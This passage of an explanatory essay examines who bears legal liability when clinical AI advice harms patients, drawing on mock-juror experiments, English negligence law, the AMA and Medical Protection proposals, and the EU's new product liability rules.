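In the 2020 experiment, the AI's support and giving the standard dose both reduced blame, but the AI's support had the larger effect. It raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. In the 2023 American sample, the effects were smaller, at 0.42 and 0.29 points respectively, although the researchers had also changed the wording of the question.

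When a recommendation departs from standard practice, the important comparison is between the second and third rows. Price and colleagues thought a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice would be safe, but the 2020 participants rated that doctor slightly less reasonable than one who accepted it. The difference was not statistically significant in the three later samples, so rejecting the advice gave the doctor no extra protection in any of the four groups.

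This doesn't show that jurors would approve of following every unusual recommendation. The patient always came to harm, so a doctor who accepted the advice had followed bad advice, and one who rejected it had ignored good advice. Some participants may have blamed the doctor who rejected good advice with the benefit of hindsight. Participants also had no expert to tell them how dangerous five times the usual dose might be. The system had regulatory approval and was part of the hospital's routine, so jurors might have less sympathy for a doctor who took the same advice from a public chatbot.

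### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient sued. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed, and 78.7% in a case about lung cancer.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had agreed that the scan was normal. They were also more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong.

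Error rates matter because a lawsuit shows jurors an unrepresentative sample of the radiologist's decisions. In the earlier mammogram example, a radiologist who rejects 100 of the AI's flags is right about 98 times, but only the other two patients have a reason to sue. Jurors who don't know the error rate see only that the radiologist rejected a correct flag.

The same team published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, in which 282 participants judged the brain-bleed case. In one version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

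That difference could matter even more in a jury room. If 12 jurors were chosen at random from a population split 75 to 25 against the radiologist, a majority of them would start out against the radiologist about 95% of the time. With a 53 to 47 split, that falls to about 47%. But the starting majority doesn't settle the verdict, because jurors deliberate and many courts require them to be unanimous or nearly so.

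The second experiment gives doctors a legal reason to record their own view before seeing the AI's, but it does not show that reading a scan twice catches more bleeds. It also bears only indirectly on departures from majority practice, because the AI had detected a brain bleed, which nobody disputes needs treatment, and was not recommending anything unusual.

Real lawsuits differ from all these experiments in ways that probably favor a doctor who gave standard care. Most claims settle. In those that don't, each side calls experts and the judge explains the law. A judge can also end a case before the jury decides it if the doctor clearly met the standard of care. The doctor who rejected the nonstandard dose might therefore win in court despite the low rating. The experiments may be most useful in settlement negotiations, because both sides have to guess what a jury would do.

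### Reasonable care in England

English judges decide negligence cases without a jury, and they have so far said little about AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Barristers drafted this statement, which covers how existing law would apply to unintended harm from AI. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects judges to consider it and probably to find it persuasive.

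The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement concludes that ordinary negligence law can deal with AI, although Law Gazette quotes it as saying that nobody appears to have used the law that way yet. Professionals must take reasonable care in choosing an AI system, understanding it and checking its output. The care required depends on the profession, the task and the situation. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) warns that a clinician who doesn't understand a tool well enough will have trouble showing reasonable care.

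A professional can also be negligent for *not* using AI. The statement's example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is good at finding tumors. *Bolam* and *Bolitho* would still apply, so the radiologist could argue that a responsible body of colleagues also works without the system and has logical reasons for doing so. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) quotes a similar example of a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool to a client with a huge number of documents to review.

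Doctors with a duty to consult an AI system would not have to follow its recommendations. If every competent hospital eventually used a system that assesses lung clots, a doctor who never opened it might be negligent. But a doctor would be using the system properly if she read its recommendation to monitor a patient, found that nobody had scanned the left leg, and prescribed anticoagulants instead.

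An AI system is not a legal person, so an employer can't be vicariously liable for it as it is for a careless employee. But an NHS trust has a *non-delegable duty* to its patients, which means that it remains responsible for their care even if someone else provides part of it. A trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool can't escape liability by blaming the developer. In Mishcon de Reya's reading of the statement, this is true even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the tool. The trust can then try to recover what it pays from the developer.

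Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it could not have foreseen. Mandagere gives the statement's example of scan-reading software, whose developer may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot.

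### Proving that the decision caused the harm

A patient must prove both that the doctor was careless and that the carelessness probably caused the injury. Suppose the doctor approved monitoring after glancing at the AI's summary for 20 seconds. If a careful doctor would also have approved monitoring after reading the whole record, the carelessness made no difference and the claim fails.

Now suppose that a careful doctor would have given anticoagulants. Among patients like this one, three in 100 have another clot if doctors only monitor them, compared with one in 100 on anticoagulants. Treatment would therefore have prevented two of every three clots among monitored patients. That gives a 67% chance that the lack of treatment caused this patient's clot, which is enough to prove causation because English courts require more than 50%. If two in 100 would still have a clot on anticoagulants,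 the chance falls to 33%, and the patient would probably lose even though the doctor was careless. For a novel treatment, these rates may be unknown.

If a doctor was negligent in not using an AI system, the patient has to show what the system would have recommended. Clyde & Co point out that this may be hard to reconstruct. The system may have changed since, or may give a different answer to the same prompt.

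When a defendant's own breach of duty has made something hard to prove, English judges can view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would apply this to a developer who should have logged a system's inputs but didn't, and to a professional who should have recorded why an output was reliable but didn't. A doctor who fails to keep a decision record could therefore lack useful evidence and also have their remaining evidence judged more critically.

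When science can't show whether a breach caused an injury, a court can sometimes accept proof that the breach materially increased the risk of that injury. If several careless parties together caused one injury, it may be enough to prove that each materially contributed to it. The statement suggests that courts could extend these exceptions to AI, but they don't have to.

According to Mishcon de Reya, courts could also reduce damages for someone who carelessly contributed to harm from AI. For example, a patient being monitored who knowingly skipped a follow-up scan might receive less.

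Responsibility is hardest to assign when everyone behaved reasonably. A doctor who had good reason to rely on the system was not negligent, even if its advice was wrong. Clyde & Co expect patients harmed in this way to seek compensation from the company that developed or supplied the system. But strict liability for defective products, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies in Great Britain mainly to physical goods, so it may cover AI inside a scanner but probably not a chatbot.

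### What doctors' organizations want

In an October 2026 issue brief, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, divided responsibility among physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy AI. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when they have little control over how others build and deploy it. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms that determine who covers whose losses after a lawsuit, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

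In November the AMA went further and called for legislation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the policy, which would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the policy, companies would have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

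Medical Protection, a British organization that defends doctors against claims, proposes a narrower change. Its paper *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) asks the government to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability. Doctors would remain liable for negligence, but patients could more easily bring claims against the developer.

In one of its invented cases, an AI system wrongly recommends increasing a 69-year-old woman's dose of warfarin, an anticoagulant, after she has had diarrhea and vomiting. Her family doctor agrees, and a week later she is in the hospital with a serious bleed. Medical Protection thinks the developer should share the liability. That seems right, but it also seems right for the doctor to bear some of it. An illness like this can strengthen warfarin's effect, and the doctor knew she had been ill, so the doctor had good reason to question the increase.

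Both organizations represent doctors and have an interest in shifting liability to others. In its reply to Medical Protection, the law firm Marks & Clerk argues that courts can already use negligence law to divide blame between a hospital that bought a system carelessly and a manufacturer that exaggerated the system's performance. It adds that patients may find an AI company hard to pursue if it is insolvent or in another country. The AMA's insurance requirement would help with insolvency. But the firm concedes that with so few decided cases, nobody can predict how courts would divide blame.

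### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union has already made the change that Medical Protection wants. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that are not part of a device. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, so hospitals will keep using some systems that fall under the old rules. The EU dropped a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have changed the rules on proving fault.

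Medical Protection's paper explains that the new directive lets a patient claim against software developers and importers as well as manufacturers. The claim can concern a later update or something the system learned after its sale. Companies can't use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. If a system is so complex that the patient would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one as long as it is at least probable.

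Britain does not have to follow the directive, though Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from December 9. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing whether the British rules should cover software.

Strict liability still requires a defect, which seriously limits its use when an unusual recommendation leads to harm. A system that is right in 90% of cases isn't necessarily defective just because it was wrong for one patient. If monitoring was a reasonable choice and the 75-year-old had a second clot anyway, there may be neither negligence nor a defect, in which case the patient would receive no compensation.

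In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie accepts that such a patient has no claim, because tort law exists to redress wrongs and nobody has committed one. Sie proposes a no-fault program that would compensate people injured by medical AI whether or not anyone was at fault. This is attractive when the AI's advice departs from majority practice, because the patient bears part of the risk of finding out whether a new idea works. But the program would still have to distinguish injuries caused by the AI's advice from the ordinary course of the disease, so much of the problem of causation would remain.

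### Who controls what

Responsibility is easier to divide after identifying what each party could have done differently.

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | Whether to follow the advice for this patient, what to check first and what to tell the patient | Missing something that a careful check would have found |
| Employer | Which system to buy, how to train staff, how much time they have and whether anyone tracks results | An unsuitable system, or a review process that can't work |
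| Developer | Data, design, testing, updates and what users learn about the system's weaknesses | Flaws that users can't see, and misleading claims |
| Regulator | Which products companies may sell and what they must disclose | Weak or late rules, though usually to legislators and not by paying patients |

In the worked example, the language model misread the record of a leg scan. If the record clearly showed only one leg and the doctor had ten minutes to read it but took twenty seconds, the doctor is mainly at fault. If the hospital allowed only two minutes, much of the fault is the hospital's. If the developer knew its model often confused left and right but told nobody, it should share the blame, even though a careful doctor could have caught the error.

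Contracts can change who is liable. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The software's developer was not liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Such a clause establishes who makes the decision, but it doesn't show whether the doctor had the information to make it well. Patients don't negotiate these agreements and rarely see them, which is a good reason for the EU's rule against using contracts to limit liability to patients.

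### Whether doctors should take the blame

Medical Protection's main objection to the current law is that doctors can become "liability sinks", taking the blame for systems they did not design and can't inspect. A doctor may face a negligence claim for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice. The usual reply is that doctors have the last chance to stop a bad recommendation, and that shielding them from liability would remove a reason to check.

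Both arguments are partly right because doctors can check the patient's record, the cited studies and whether the conclusion follows, but they can't see a flaw in the training data. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 2,000 unusual recommendations a year, and ten contain errors that would each cause $500,000 of harm. Checking all 2,000 costs $100,000 in doctors' time and catches eight of the errors, which avoids $4 million of harm. The other two come from a hidden flaw that the developer could fix for $300,000, avoiding another $1 million of harm.

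It makes sense for doctors, hospitals and developers each to bear the cost of the errors they could have prevented. If the law shields doctors and their hospital completely, they have no financial reason to pay for checks on the AI's recommendations, and if they pay for every error, the developer has little financial reason to fix flaws in the AI.

The AMA's proposal could achieve this, depending on what "as intended" means. If the intended use of a product includes checking its advice against the patient's record, a doctor who skips the check gets no protection. If intended use means only entering the data correctly and reading the answer, even a doctor who approves every recommendation would be protected. Developers usually write the instructions, so they might demand checks that no doctor has time for, which would put the blame back on doctors.

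But the reply assumes that fear of a lawsuit makes doctors check the AI's recommendation, when it may just make them agree with it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He thinks this pushes radiologists to order unnecessary follow-up tests. In the chemotherapy experiments, jurors judged doctors no more favorably for rejecting the unusual dose than for accepting it, so a doctor who cared only about jurors' reactions could have accepted it without checking anything.

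Mock jurors put less blame on the radiologist who read the scan twice, which suggests that they gave credit for checking when they could see it. A better rule than a general shield would protect doctors whose records show that they examined the case and had reasons for their decision, whether they followed the AI or rejected it. The hospital would have to give them time to examine cases and record their reasons. If the system turned out to have a hidden flaw, the hospital would pay the patient first and then recover the money from the developer, so the patient would not have to work out which company's software had failed. Doctors would still have a reason to check for problems such as a left leg that nobody had scanned.
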